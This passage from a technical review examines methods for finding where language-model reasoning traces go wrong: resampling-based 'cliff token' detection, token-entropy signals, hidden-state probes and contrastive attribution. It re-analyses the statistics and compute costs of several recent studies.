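The most detailed experiment of this kind is the 2026 study of cliff tokens by Ko and colleagues, whose test for a drop is defined above. They used seven open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (three sizes of Qwen3, three of Llama 3 and one of Gemma 3). Each model wrote one solution to each of 100 school-level problems from GSM1K, 100 harder ones from MATH500 and 30 competition problems from AIME 2025. They kept every solution, right or wrong, and sampled 64 rollouts from every token.

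In one trace, Llama-3.1-8B had to add up the distinct prime divisors of 1,092. It began the factorisation correctly with 2 × 2, then made an arithmetic mistake by writing 7 where it needed a 3. That 7 is also the cliff token. The trace could still succeed before it, but most continuations after it ended in a wrong answer, and this one gave 22 instead of 25.

That is not always so. In the Qwen3-4B trace described earlier, which recovered after the words "But wait", the model miscalculated a value as 443. The trace has two cliffs, and neither is at the miscalculation. At the first one $V$ fell from 0.69 to 0.34. The formula given earlier sets the threshold here at

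$$0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{64} + \frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{64}} = 0.236.$$

The actual drop was 0.35, so the token passes. At the second cliff, $V$ fell from 0.44 to 0.16, a drop of 0.28, which exceeds the threshold of 0.227.

Because the threshold is never below 0.18, a token can count as a cliff only if at least 12 of the 64 rollouts from just before it succeeded. In 52.5% of the failed traces from Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model, $V$ never got that high.

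The study found 709 cliffs in 358 of the 1,610 traces, and nearly half of the affected traces had more than one. Most of the drops were modest, since raising the constant in the test from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves only 202 cliffs. Many failed traces had no cliff. The published averages imply that a little under half of the failed GSM1K traces contained one, as did about two in five on MATH500. On AIME 2025, only 11 failed traces across all models contained one.

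### Going back to just before the cliff

To find out whether cliffs matter, Ko and colleagues took the first cliff in each affected trace and sampled 64 continuations from just before it and 64 from just after it, separate from the rollouts that had identified the cliff. They reported the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, for $k$ from 1 to 64.

On GSM1K, a single attempt by Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 60% of the time when it started before the cliff and 23% when it started after. These rates come from 21 failed traces, and the 95% interval for the difference is 23 to 50 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B on the same problems, the rates were 38% and 36%, but they come from only four traces, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

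The paper emphasizes the result with 64 attempts more, where regenerating from before the cliff succeeded at least once in every trace. The way the test picks cliffs almost guarantees this. If $V$ is 0.18 before the token, the chance that all 64 attempts fail is $0.82^{64}$, or about three in a million. Even if the detection rollouts overestimated $V$ by chance and its true value is 0.1, the chance is only about one in 850. The perfect score is therefore very weak evidence about the cliff token, and the comparison at one attempt is much more informative.

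With 64 attempts from after the first cliff, an average of 86% of the failed traces produced at least one success. The test sets no minimum for $V$ there, so it does not guarantee these successes. The model could still recover after the first cliff in most failed traces, but it had little or no chance in roughly one in seven.

The new samples can also be used to check the size of the drops. A test that keeps only large measured drops will tend to select tokens whose first estimate was too high or whose second was too low, so new rollouts should show a smaller difference, and they do. Across the 242 failed traces, the difference at one attempt averages 0.23. For the Qwen3 models alone it is 0.16 and for Gemma 0.13, both below 0.18, the smallest measured drop that the test accepts. At least some of these cliffs must therefore have been much smaller than they first appeared, or absent.

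Of the affected traces described earlier, 32.4% still ended in the right answer. This share rose with model size in both families, reaching 51.5% for Qwen3-8B. Ko and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at correcting themselves. But in the 17 Qwen3-8B traces that recovered, the average drop at the first cliff was only 0.04 in the new samples, so most of those traces probably had very little to recover from.

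The evidence for rollback lacks a comparison with starting over on the same problems. If the Llama-3.1-8B traces began with a $V$ of around 0.6, returning to just before the cliff would be no more likely to succeed than starting over. It would still avoid regenerating the text before that point.

Ko and colleagues compared cliffs with critical tokens as restore points, and cliffs gave the higher success rate in 18 of 19 combinations of model and benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the rates were 0.434 for cliffs and 0.115 for critical tokens, counting failed traces without the relevant token as zero. The definitions make this result likely. $V$ must be at least 0.18 before a cliff, but it can already be close to zero before a critical token, which can come at the end of a long decline. The first cliff also can't come after a critical token, apart from sampling error, because $V$ stays below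 0.05 from then on. The comparison is a fair reason to prefer cliffs as restore points, but it doesn't show that critical tokens are worse at identifying when the run became hopeless.

### Near-certain cliffs

Ko and colleagues sort cliffs into three types, based on which token the model wrote and the token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A deterministic cliff is the model's most probable token at a position where the entropy is below 0.056, which means the model gave it a probability above 99%. An uncertain cliff is also the most probable token, but the entropy is higher. A sampled-off cliff is a less probable token picked by random sampling.

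The table gives the share of cliffs of each type. A few cliffs fit none of the types, so some rows add up to slightly less than 100%. The last column gives the difference in single-attempt success rate between starting before the first cliff and starting after it, averaged over all of a model's affected traces, both failed and successful.

| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Average drop in new samples |
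|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% | 0.13 |

Within both families, the deterministic share rises with size. Ko and colleagues conclude that as models grow, their errors come less from unlucky draws and more from tokens they were nearly certain to choose. If this were right, rollback would be less useful for larger models, because a model that returns to such a point will write the same token again at least 99 times in 100.

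However, the deterministic cliffs must be almost entirely sampling error. As shown earlier, a near-certain token can lower $V$ by at most 0.01 unless the rollouts used different settings from the original trace, and the study used the same temperature and sampling limits for both. The last column of the table supports this, because the four models with the highest deterministic shares have the four smallest drops in new samples.

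The counts are also about what chance would produce. At the false-alarm rate calculated earlier for a $V$ near one half, about 15,000 near-certain tokens would produce 46 deterministic cliffs by chance, as many as were found for Qwen3-8B. A single AIME trace could run to 8,192 tokens.

Sampling error should affect other types of token too. About 69% of all Qwen3-8B's tokens were deterministic by the same standard, compared with 47.9% of its cliffs. If false alarms are equally common at every type of token, they make up roughly two thirds of this model's cliffs, but only about an eighth of Llama-3.2-1B's. This is a rough estimate, but it offers a simpler explanation of the trend with size. Larger models have fewer real drops, so a larger share of the cliffs that the test finds are noise.

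Ko and colleagues offer other evidence that deterministic cliffs are real. They gave Qwen3-0.6B the text before each of Qwen3-8B's 46 deterministic cliffs, and the smaller model ranked the same token first in 44 cases. When they gave Qwen3-8B the text before the smaller model's 37 cliffs, the two models agreed every time. They interpret this agreement as a bias shared by the whole model family. But most tokens in any solution are near-certain, such as the second half of a word or a digit copied from the line above, and two related models should agree on nearly all of them.

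A model can make a mistake with complete confidence. $V$ already reflects such a mistake before the model writes it, just as it reflects the agent's habit of not comparing postcodes. If an earlier choice led the model towards the mistake, that choice is the place to go back to.

The evidence that the cliff token was a mistake is stronger for the other two types. The researchers replaced the token at 17 sampled-off cliffs from Qwen3-8B with the model's first choice, and $V$ rose in 15 cases. They also trained three models to avoid the cliff token at single positions. For Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy on the school-level benchmark GSM8K rose from 61.5% to 66.8% after training on either uncertain or sampled-off cliffs, and to 63.7% after training on deterministic ones. The researchers' explanation for the smaller gain is that training can hardly shift a probability of 99.9%. A smaller gain would also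 be expected if most deterministic cliff tokens were not mistakes.

### The cost of checking every token

Estimating $V$ at every token is expensive because each rollout has to be written out to the end. From position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, each of $N$ rollouts is about $T - t$ tokens long. The total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} N\,(T-t) = \frac{N\,T(T-1)}{2} \approx \frac{N T^2}{2}.$$

With 64 rollouts from each token, analysing a 500-token text requires generating about 8 million tokens, and a 1,000-token text requires 32 million. A reasoning trace of 32,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a recent model on a hard problem, would require about 33 billion.

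The published compute figures follow this pattern. Lin and colleagues used an average of 581,425 extra tokens per school-level solution and 7.6 million per competition-level one. Forking Paths Analysis, which repeats the sampling for every plausible alternative, used about a million tokens per text. In the cliff study, a GSM1K trace took 0.6 GPU-hours on average, a MATH500 trace 3.0 and an AIME trace 7.5. The study took 4,047 GPU-hours in total, and would have taken more if Ko and colleagues had not limited the AIME rollouts to 4,096 tokens and stopped sampling once $V$ had been zero for 20 tokens in a row.

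Checking only every few tokens takes less computation. Ko and colleagues tried this on their own data, flagging a stretch of text when $V$ at its two ends differed by more than the threshold. With stretches of four tokens, they found 40.7% of the cliffs, and 39.8% of the flagged stretches contained no cliff. With stretches of 32 tokens, they found 34.5% of the cliffs. They attribute the misses to $V$ recovering before the end of a stretch, and the false alarms to small drops that together exceed the threshold.

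Recoveries can't easily explain so many misses. The expected value of $V$ at the next token equals its current value, so a real drop has no general tendency to reverse within the next three tokens. But a drop caused by sampling error does, because the next estimate comes from a new set of rollouts. By the rough estimate above, about 40% of the 709 cliffs are false alarms, and most of those would disappear when only the ends of a stretch count. The coarse check therefore probably finds more than 40.7% of the real cliffs. This would also explain why recall drops so little between four tokens and 32.

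### Separating sampling error from real forks

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the movement in these curves is sampling error. An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The study used 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, an ordinary one resampled at every token and a reasoning one resampled at every sentence. It ran 200 rollouts for each plausible alternative and generated 1.77 billion tokens in all.

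For two of the questions, the study split 1,000 rollouts into separate groups and compared the groups' answer distributions at the same position. If the differences are pure sampling error, they should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was −0.49, and the differences were within 2% of what random draws alone would produce. With enough rollouts, most of the jagged movement disappeared, leaving long flat or slowly drifting stretches with a few sharp forks between them.

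The researchers then used this shape to reduce the number of rollouts needed. A change-point algorithm first divides the text into segments. Within each segment, the method pools the answers from neighbouring positions, giving closer ones more weight. It never pools across a segment boundary, so it should not smooth out the abrupt change at a fork. It chooses the settings that best predict a held-out part of the sample.

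Smoothing helps most when there are few rollouts. With measurements at every token and five rollouts for each alternative, smoothed estimates were as accurate as unsmoothed estimates from 22 times as many rollouts. The gain was sevenfold with 30 rollouts and 1.6-fold with 100. Measuring only every fourth token reduced the gain to 5.0-fold with five rollouts and 3.3-fold with 30, and eliminated it with 100.

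These figures are averages over whole texts, and $V$ is flat over most of a text. The method does less well near forks, which the study defines as places where the answers at neighbouring positions differ by more than a threshold. It measures the difference with a distance that equals the change in $V$ when the only outcomes are right and wrong. Smoothing helped near forks at a threshold of 0.10 but not at 0.15, and at 0.20, with 21 questions left, smoothed estimates were slightly worse than raw ones. This is probably because a boundary placed even one token too early or too late mixes answers from both sides of the fork, which distorts the estimate more when the fork is larger.

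A cliff token needs a measured drop of at least 0.18, so it falls in the range where smoothing brings little or no benefit. With 30 rollouts, spacing the measurements more widely also raised the error near forks, from 0.07 at every fourth token to 0.16 at every sixteenth, where the analysis had in effect missed the fork. The method's error bars are also too narrow. On the questions used to develop it, its 90% intervals contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time.

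Smoothing is therefore better for ruling out flat stretches than for measuring a fork. Bigelow and colleagues suggest choosing which positions to sample during the analysis. For example, a smoothed first pass could narrow a text of 1,000 tokens down to 20 suspect ones. Sampling 1,000 new continuations from each of those would take 20,000 in total, compared with 64,000 for the usual 64 at every token. The standard error of a measured drop would also fall from about 0.09 to about 0.02 when $V$ is near one half, small enough to tell most real cliffs from false alarms.

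## Confidence signals read during generation

The probability distribution from which the software draws each token is another source of evidence. Reading it takes less computation than resampling and adds almost none to generation, because the model has to compute the distribution anyway. A monitor can also use it while the model is still writing.

### Four measures of confidence

Let $p_v$ be the probability of token $v$ at some position, and let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the largest and second-largest of these probabilities. Four measures are in common use:

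- Token entropy, $H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, is larger when the model spreads its probability over more tokens.
- Negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p$ for the token in question, is larger when the token was less likely.
- The top-two margin, $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$, is small when two tokens are almost tied.
- Maximum probability is simply $p_{(1)}$.

The table compares a position with three plausible tokens and a position with one.

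| Measure | Probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Probabilities 0.99, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.03 nats | 0.056 nats |
| Negative log-likelihood of the top token | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Top-two margin | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Maximum probability | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. An entropy of 1.03 nats is equivalent to a uniform choice among $e^{1.03} \approx 2.8$ tokens.

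Negative log-likelihood is the only one of the four that can depend on which token is drawn. In the first column, drawing the token whose probability is 0.2 gives a negative log-likelihood of 1.61, while the entropy is 1.03 whichever token is drawn. All four also depend on temperature. Two candidates whose scores differ by 1 have an entropy of 0.58 nats at a temperature of 1 and 0.37 at 0.5, so an entropy threshold from one study may not suit another that used a different temperature.

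### What low confidence can show

Looking for low-confidence decisions makes sense because, as shown earlier, a token with probability $p$ can lower $V$ by at most $1-p$. A token written with high confidence therefore cannot cause a large drop in $V$.

Low confidence at a token doesn't establish that the output went wrong there, because the model may only be unsure about wording. Suppose the agent in the address example is equally likely to begin a sentence with "So" or "Therefore". The entropy is 0.69 nats, but $V$ is 0.68 either way. At step 2 the agent picks the right person with probability 0.66 and the wrong one with probability 0.34. If a single token settles that choice, its entropy is slightly lower, at 0.64 nats, but $V$ rises to 0.90 if the agent picks the right person and falls to 0.25 if it picks the wrong one.

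A model can also be confident and wrong. If comparing the postcode at step 3 would raise $V$ to 0.90, the values in the example imply that the agent compares it only about 4% of the time. The entropy of that choice is only 0.18 nats, so a monitor that flags uncertainty would miss the agent's most serious recurring error, which is skipping this comparison.

Cliff tokens, the sharp drops in $V$ that Ko and colleagues measured, can be used to test the theory. As shown earlier, the near-certain cliffs are almost entirely sampling error. If they were real, a confidence signal would miss up to half of the places where a trace goes wrong. The other cliffs fit the theory well. Ko and colleagues report that in the smallest Llama model, tokens other than the model's first choice made up 62.2% of cliffs but only 3.6% of all tokens. Positions with an entropy of at least 0.056 nats made up about a quarter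 of that model's tokens and 91% of its cliffs.

The same threshold would be nearly useless as an alarm. Across the seven models, 22% to 36% of tokens exceeded it, or 45 to 71 tokens in a 200-token solution, while the average trace had fewer than one cliff.

### High-entropy tokens

The best-known study of high-entropy tokens, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), is about training. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write over a million tokens of reasoning on competition mathematics problems at a temperature of 1. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20% were above 0.672 nats. Among frequent tokens, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which connect one part of the reasoning to the next. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions. The researchers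 call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens".

These figures help explain why Bigelow and colleagues found long flat stretches between forks. A real drop of 0.18, the smallest that Ko and colleagues' test accepts, requires a token with a probability of at most 0.82. Wherever the entropy is below 0.47 nats, the top token's probability is above 0.82. Between half and four fifths of the positions in Wang and colleagues' sample have entropy that low. A resampling study could skip these positions, except where the model wrote an unlikely token, without missing any real drop of 0.18 or more.

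To test whether the high-entropy positions matter, the researchers changed the temperature only at positions above 0.672 nats, or only at the others. Lowering it at the high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the high-entropy positions worked far better than raising it elsewhere, where it could make the model write nonsense. Much of this would happen even if the high-entropy positions only affected wording. Where the model is already certain of the next token, lowering the temperature hardly changes the output, and raising it lets in tokens that don't fit the sentence. But the loss of accuracy from lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions suggests that some of the choices made there affect the answer.

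They then trained models on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, using reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of tokens in solutions that reach the right answer. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 70.7% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6% after training on every token. The gain was 3.0 percentage points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Training on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. At a temperature of 1, the derivative of $\ln p$ with respect to a token's own score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.99 contributes very little to training. This explains why dropping such tokens does no harm, but not why it helps the larger models. Wang and colleagues think that dropping them keeps the model exploring more varied solutions.

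None of these experiments located an error or measured $V$ along a trace. The averages by word can also mislead, because entropy depends on position and can differ each time the same token appears. Digits are usually predictable, but the digit that determined the answer in the physics question described earlier was not. A high-entropy token may also be the start of a repair, since if some choices at a fork lower $V$, others must raise it.

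A more direct test of entropy as a sign of decisions comes from Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They observed that entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision, while the model works out its consequences. They therefore looked for increases from one token to the next, using

$$\Delta_t = \max\{0,\; H_t - H_{t-1}\}.$$

In an experiment on 500 competition-level problems, 16 new continuations were sampled from each of ten positions in one solution per problem. Five positions came from the tenth with the largest jumps and five from the tenth with the smallest. Continuations from the large-jump positions produced about 1.36 times as many distinct answers as those from the small-jump positions.

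The difference is real but modest, and the test probably understates what happens at the fork. New continuations vary because of every choice after the cut, so cutting at an unimportant word shortly before a major decision also produces varied answers. Comparing the answers just before and just after a token, as Forking Paths Analysis does, would isolate that token's effect. Distinct answers may also all be wrong, and a fork between two wrong answers doesn't help someone choose a restore point.

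Researchers who use entropy to choose where a model branches during training have run into the wording problem. The training method in *TreeAdv* (2026) never branches at certain listed tokens, such as spaces, brackets and formatting commands, because alternatives there rarely change the meaning. The tokens with the highest entropy also tend to sit close together, so several branches explore the same decision. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), requiring branches to be at least 10% of the text apart raised the pass rate from 12.0 to 15.3, and measuring entropy over sentences worked better still.

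### Entropy at the first faulty paragraph

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics*, the paragraph-by-paragraph study described earlier, provides the closest link between entropy and errors. Zhu and colleagues averaged token entropy over each paragraph and aligned the traces at the first faulty paragraph. Entropy was sharply higher there than in the neighbouring paragraphs. Faulty paragraphs in general had higher average entropy than sound ones, with a long tail of very high values.

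This shows that entropy tends to be high where an error begins. A monitor's usefulness depends on how often an error begins where entropy is high, which can be a very different rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that a trace has 100 paragraphs and one contains the first error. If entropy spikes in 90% of paragraphs with a first error and in 10% of the others, the trace will have about eleven spikes, at most one of which marks the error. The same problem arises in detecting any rare event.

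In 43.5% of the failed traces, only one paragraph was faulty, and the rest followed logically from what came before. If entropy returns to normal after such an error, a monitor can detect it only in that paragraph, because the later ones build on the mistake with normal entropy. In traces with several faulty paragraphs, entropy tends to stay elevated, which makes it harder to tell the first error from the later ones. The average also covers the whole faulty paragraph, so part of the rise may come after the mistake, as a result of it. Zhu and colleagues used entropy spikes at paragraph breaks to trigger short retries, but accuracy after a retry doesn't measure whether the spike marked the origin of the error.

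### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

If a trace goes wrong early, its first few hundred tokens might be enough to predict that it will fail. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tests this and proposes two kinds of failure. In committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and the early tokens predict the failure best. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on an approach, and predictions keep improving until the end of the trace.

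Their method needs only one trace per question and no access to the model's internal states. From the first $T$ tokens, with $T$ ranging from 128 to 2,048, they computed the average and the maximum of five signals:

- token entropy;
- the top-two margin;
- the negative log-likelihood of the top token;
- the number of tokens needed to reach 90% of the probability;
- the share of candidate tokens almost as likely as the top one.

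A logistic regression classifier then used these ten numbers to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. The researchers removed everything after the final answer because failed traces tend to be longer, and the classifier could otherwise have used length as a clue.

They scored the classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged traces that failed, and recall is the share of failed traces the classifier flagged. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the failure rate. The key quantity is the score from an early window minus the score from the full trace. A positive difference means reading more of the trace made detection worse.

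The score fell most clearly for Gemma4-31B on programming problems, from 0.43 using the first 256 tokens to 0.38 using 400 and 0.37 using the full trace. The 95% interval for the gain from using 256 tokens instead of the full trace was 0.015 to 0.105. For Qwen3.5-2B on graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 0.45 at 128 tokens to 0.52 at 512, then dropped to 0.43 at 1,024. For Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, the score instead rose from 0.80 at 400 tokens to 0.82 on the full trace.

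The experiments covered 23 combinations of model and benchmark, some split by difficulty. The researchers classified 14 as committed and 9 as persistent. Across the committed ones, the pooled gain from stopping early was only 0.013, with a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.020.

The paper also reports that all 14 committed cases had a positive gain, with a $p$-value of 0.00006. That test has little meaning, because the researchers labelled a case as committed only if it had a positive gain. Chance alone can also easily produce the label. A case counts as weakly committed if just one window has a more than 80% probability of a positive gain. If early and full windows were equally good and six windows varied independently, at least one would pass 74% of the time. Real windows overlap heavily, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 20%. Persistent cases can also be hard to distinguish from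 committed ones. On programming problems, Qwen3.5-122B counts as persistent, although its first 128 tokens scored 0.61 and its full trace 0.59, a difference well within the margin of error.

A decline after the best window also has a simpler explanation than early commitment, which is that averaging over more tokens dilutes the early signal. If ten of the first 128 tokens each have 2 nats more entropy than usual, they raise the average by 0.16 nats over those 128 tokens but by only 0.01 over 2,048. The classifier for the full trace receives only the diluted average, while one that received the early and late averages separately could ignore the late ones. The later tokens may therefore still contain useful information, even though including them makes the single average less useful.

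Thoria and colleagues call the best window size the commitment point, whereas this report earlier defined that term as the last step at which choosing again could have changed the outcome. They selected one of six window sizes for a whole set of traces, and one set can mix both kinds of failure. They also didn't resample the traces, so nobody knows whether the failed ones could still have succeeded after that point. For rollback, the result gives at most a rough range to search.

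They also compared the signals with repeated sampling. For three models on the science questions, they drew 15 complete answers per question and measured how often the answers agreed. Agreement predicted failure with a score of about 0.78, compared with 0.42 for the signals from a single trace. Adding the signals to agreement improved the score by 0.026 to 0.045, but the intervals for these gains included zero. Agreement was also much stronger than the single-trace signals for Gemma4-31B, the only committed model of the three, even though the theory predicts that agreement should work poorly for committed models because they would repeat the same wrong answer.

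Even so, the weaker signal could save work. The 30% of questions on which Gemma was most confident included none of the 20 that the majority vote got wrong. Repeated sampling could therefore have been skipped for those questions without loss, although 20 failures is a small number to base a rule on.

### Reading the outcome from hidden states

The next-token distribution describes only the next token, while the model's internal state may contain information about where the text is going. At every position, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called its hidden state or activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers. A linear probe for the final answer computes

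$$\hat o_t = \text{softmax}(W h_t + b),$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, and training sets the weights $W$ and $b$. If the prediction is good, it can replace the rollouts that would otherwise be necessary to estimate the distribution of final answers, $o_t$.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-3B on ten multiple-choice mathematics questions. They estimated $o_t$ by resampling, then trained linear probes on the model's hidden states to predict it. They measured the error by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The best probes had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Probes on the hidden states of a different model, Gemma-2-2B, reading the same text, had an error of 0.19. Most of the information needed for the prediction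 was therefore available from the text alone. The rest may be information about how Llama itself would continue the text, or Llama's hidden states may be better representations of the text.

The test was also fairly easy because the researchers used held-out token positions rather than new questions. Since $o_t$ is nearly constant over long stretches, a held-out token usually has almost the same answer distribution as its neighbours in the training data, so a probe can do well by recognising which part of the text the token comes from.

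They also tested whether they could change the outcome by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the hidden states as the model writes. The vector was the average hidden state in runs that gave the desired answer minus the average in runs that gave other answers. In one question, selling a book for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the model has to find the result of selling it for 25.75, which is a 3% profit. Steering towards this correct answer worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss" in "calculate the loss", and almost never worked afterwards. The answer distribution from resampling changed abruptly at the same word, so the outcome in this trace was open until the model wrote the word that decided it. The match between the two methods supports the resampling evidence, though the steering experiments covered only four questions.

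Results can differ greatly for larger models on easier questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Linear probes on the hidden state of a single token did no better than chance on new questions, which is another reason to doubt that Zur and colleagues' probes would carry over. Boppana and colleagues therefore used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give the hidden state at each earlier position. They trained the probes to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. They compared this method with cutting off the reasoning and forcing the model to answer, and with having a second model read the text so far and state whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

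On MMLU-Redux, an easier, broad test that relies mainly on recall, both the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before the reader could find it in the text. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident in one answer at the start and never dropped below that. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually together. Model size also mattered, since on MMLU-Redux the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

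The later reasoning often contributed little to the answer. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's choice, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

### When the decision comes before the words

The probes in *Reasoning Theater* predict what the model will answer, not whether the answer is right. If a probe can read a wrong answer before the first word of reasoning, $V$ is already low at that point, and no later token can cause a large drop. The error then originates in the wording of the question, in earlier text such as a tool's output, or in what the model learned during training.

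No hidden decision survives a rollback, because the model computes its hidden states from the prefix. Restoring the same text restores the same states, apart from tiny numerical differences. However, the prefix at every restore point within the trace already favours the same answer. If a well-calibrated probe gives that answer a 90% probability, on average only one in ten new attempts will produce a different answer, and that answer may also be wrong.

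A probe can also read an answer from the hidden states before the model has committed to it. In one example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a short Python 3 program. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, the reasoning turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Stopping at 90% confidence would have kept the wrong answer. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. Testing this requires changing the hidden states or the text.

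The distinction affects what a repair should change. Suppose the agent in the address example always picks the first of two people with the same name, and a probe can read this choice as soon as the customer list appears. The agent might write a paragraph that seems to weigh the two records before it opens the first. If we rolled back to the start of that paragraph, the agent would write a different paragraph but still open the same record. Searching by postcode, the repair suggested earlier, would change the prefix that determines the choice.

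## Attribution: tracing a wrong token back to what caused it

Low confidence shows where a model was undecided, but not which part of the earlier text led to the error. Attribution methods estimate how much each earlier token, sentence or internal state contributed to an output. A large contribution suggests where to look for the origin of an error, and most of these methods need far less computation than resampling. Their main weakness is that a correct sentence can also contribute heavily to a mistake.

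### Comparing the wrong token with a right one

If someone wants to know why a model wrote a comma, most of the prefix is part of the answer, because it all helps to make the text grammatical. Contrastive attribution narrows the question to why the model wrote a comma and not, for example, the word "and". Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied it to failures on standard benchmarks. The procedure has five steps:

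1. Find the first wrong token in the failed output and call it $a$.
2. Choose a token $b$ that would have been right in the same place.
3. Take the difference of their scores, $\Delta = z_a - z_b$. At a temperature of 1, the model is $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely to write $a$ as $b$.
4. Split $\Delta$ into contributions from the hidden states of the last layer, split each of those into contributions from the layer below, and continue down to the tokens of the prefix.
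5. Add up the contributions that reach each token. The sum is the token's relevance. It is positive if the token favoured the wrong choice and negative if it favoured the right one.

The splitting is easy for a weighted sum. If $y = 1.5x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, then $y$ is 2, of which $x_1$ contributes 3 and $x_2$ contributes −1. Each contribution is the input multiplied by the derivative of $y$ with respect to that input. For a hidden state $h$ with components $h_k$, the same rule gives

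$$R(h) = \sum_k h_k \, \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial h_k}.$$

One backward pass through the model, the calculation normally used in training, produces these derivatives for every token and layer. But some parts of a language model are not weighted sums, so Tan and colleagues used a method called AttnLRP, which adjusts the derivatives so that these non-linear parts behave roughly like linear ones. As a result, the relevances don't add up exactly to $\Delta$.

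Attribution produces a heatmap over the prefix. In one failure, a user asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against writing one, as it did in the larger Qwen3-4B, but it didn't.

For harder cases, the researchers built an attribution graph, which also records how relevance passes between hidden states from one layer to the next. In one of these cases, the model should have written a pair of angle brackets but wrote "First", which scored 5.25 higher and was therefore about 190 times as likely as the brackets. The heatmap showed that the request for brackets counted against "First". The graph showed that the brackets scored higher at layer 16 of 28, but "First" scored higher in the later layers.

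### What the heatmaps explained

The researchers collected 926 failures on four benchmarks. Most came from Qwen3-0.6B, and those on agent tasks came from Qwen3-4B. They could analyse a failure only if it had a clear first wrong token and an alternative that passed their tests.

| Benchmark | Failures | Clean pairs | No valid alternative | No clear first wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% | 0% |
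| GAIA2 (agent tasks) | 300 | 17.0% | 68% | 5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% | 6.7% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% | 43.3% |

Smaller numbers of cases dropped out because the model never stopped writing or because the score difference was below 1. The published shares for IFEval add up to 107%, so the breakdown is approximate.

Four language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each proposed a candidate for the first wrong token, and people checked the cases in which at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models picked exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and came within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89%. Attribution played no part in this search, so the method explains a wrong token that has already been found. It could still lead further back if the heatmap identified an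 earlier token as the reason for the wrong one.

The test for the alternative is more informative about rollback than the heatmap is. The researchers required the continuation to be correct once the alternative replaced the wrong token. Replacing a single token therefore repaired at least 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. Some of the alternatives came from a stronger model or from a person, so the original model might not have found them by sampling again. The researchers also used greedy decoding, so after a plain rollback the model would write the same wrong token every time.

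The test also excludes failures that no single token can repair. Tan and colleagues leave for future work the errors that build up over several steps, although tracing back would be most useful for these.

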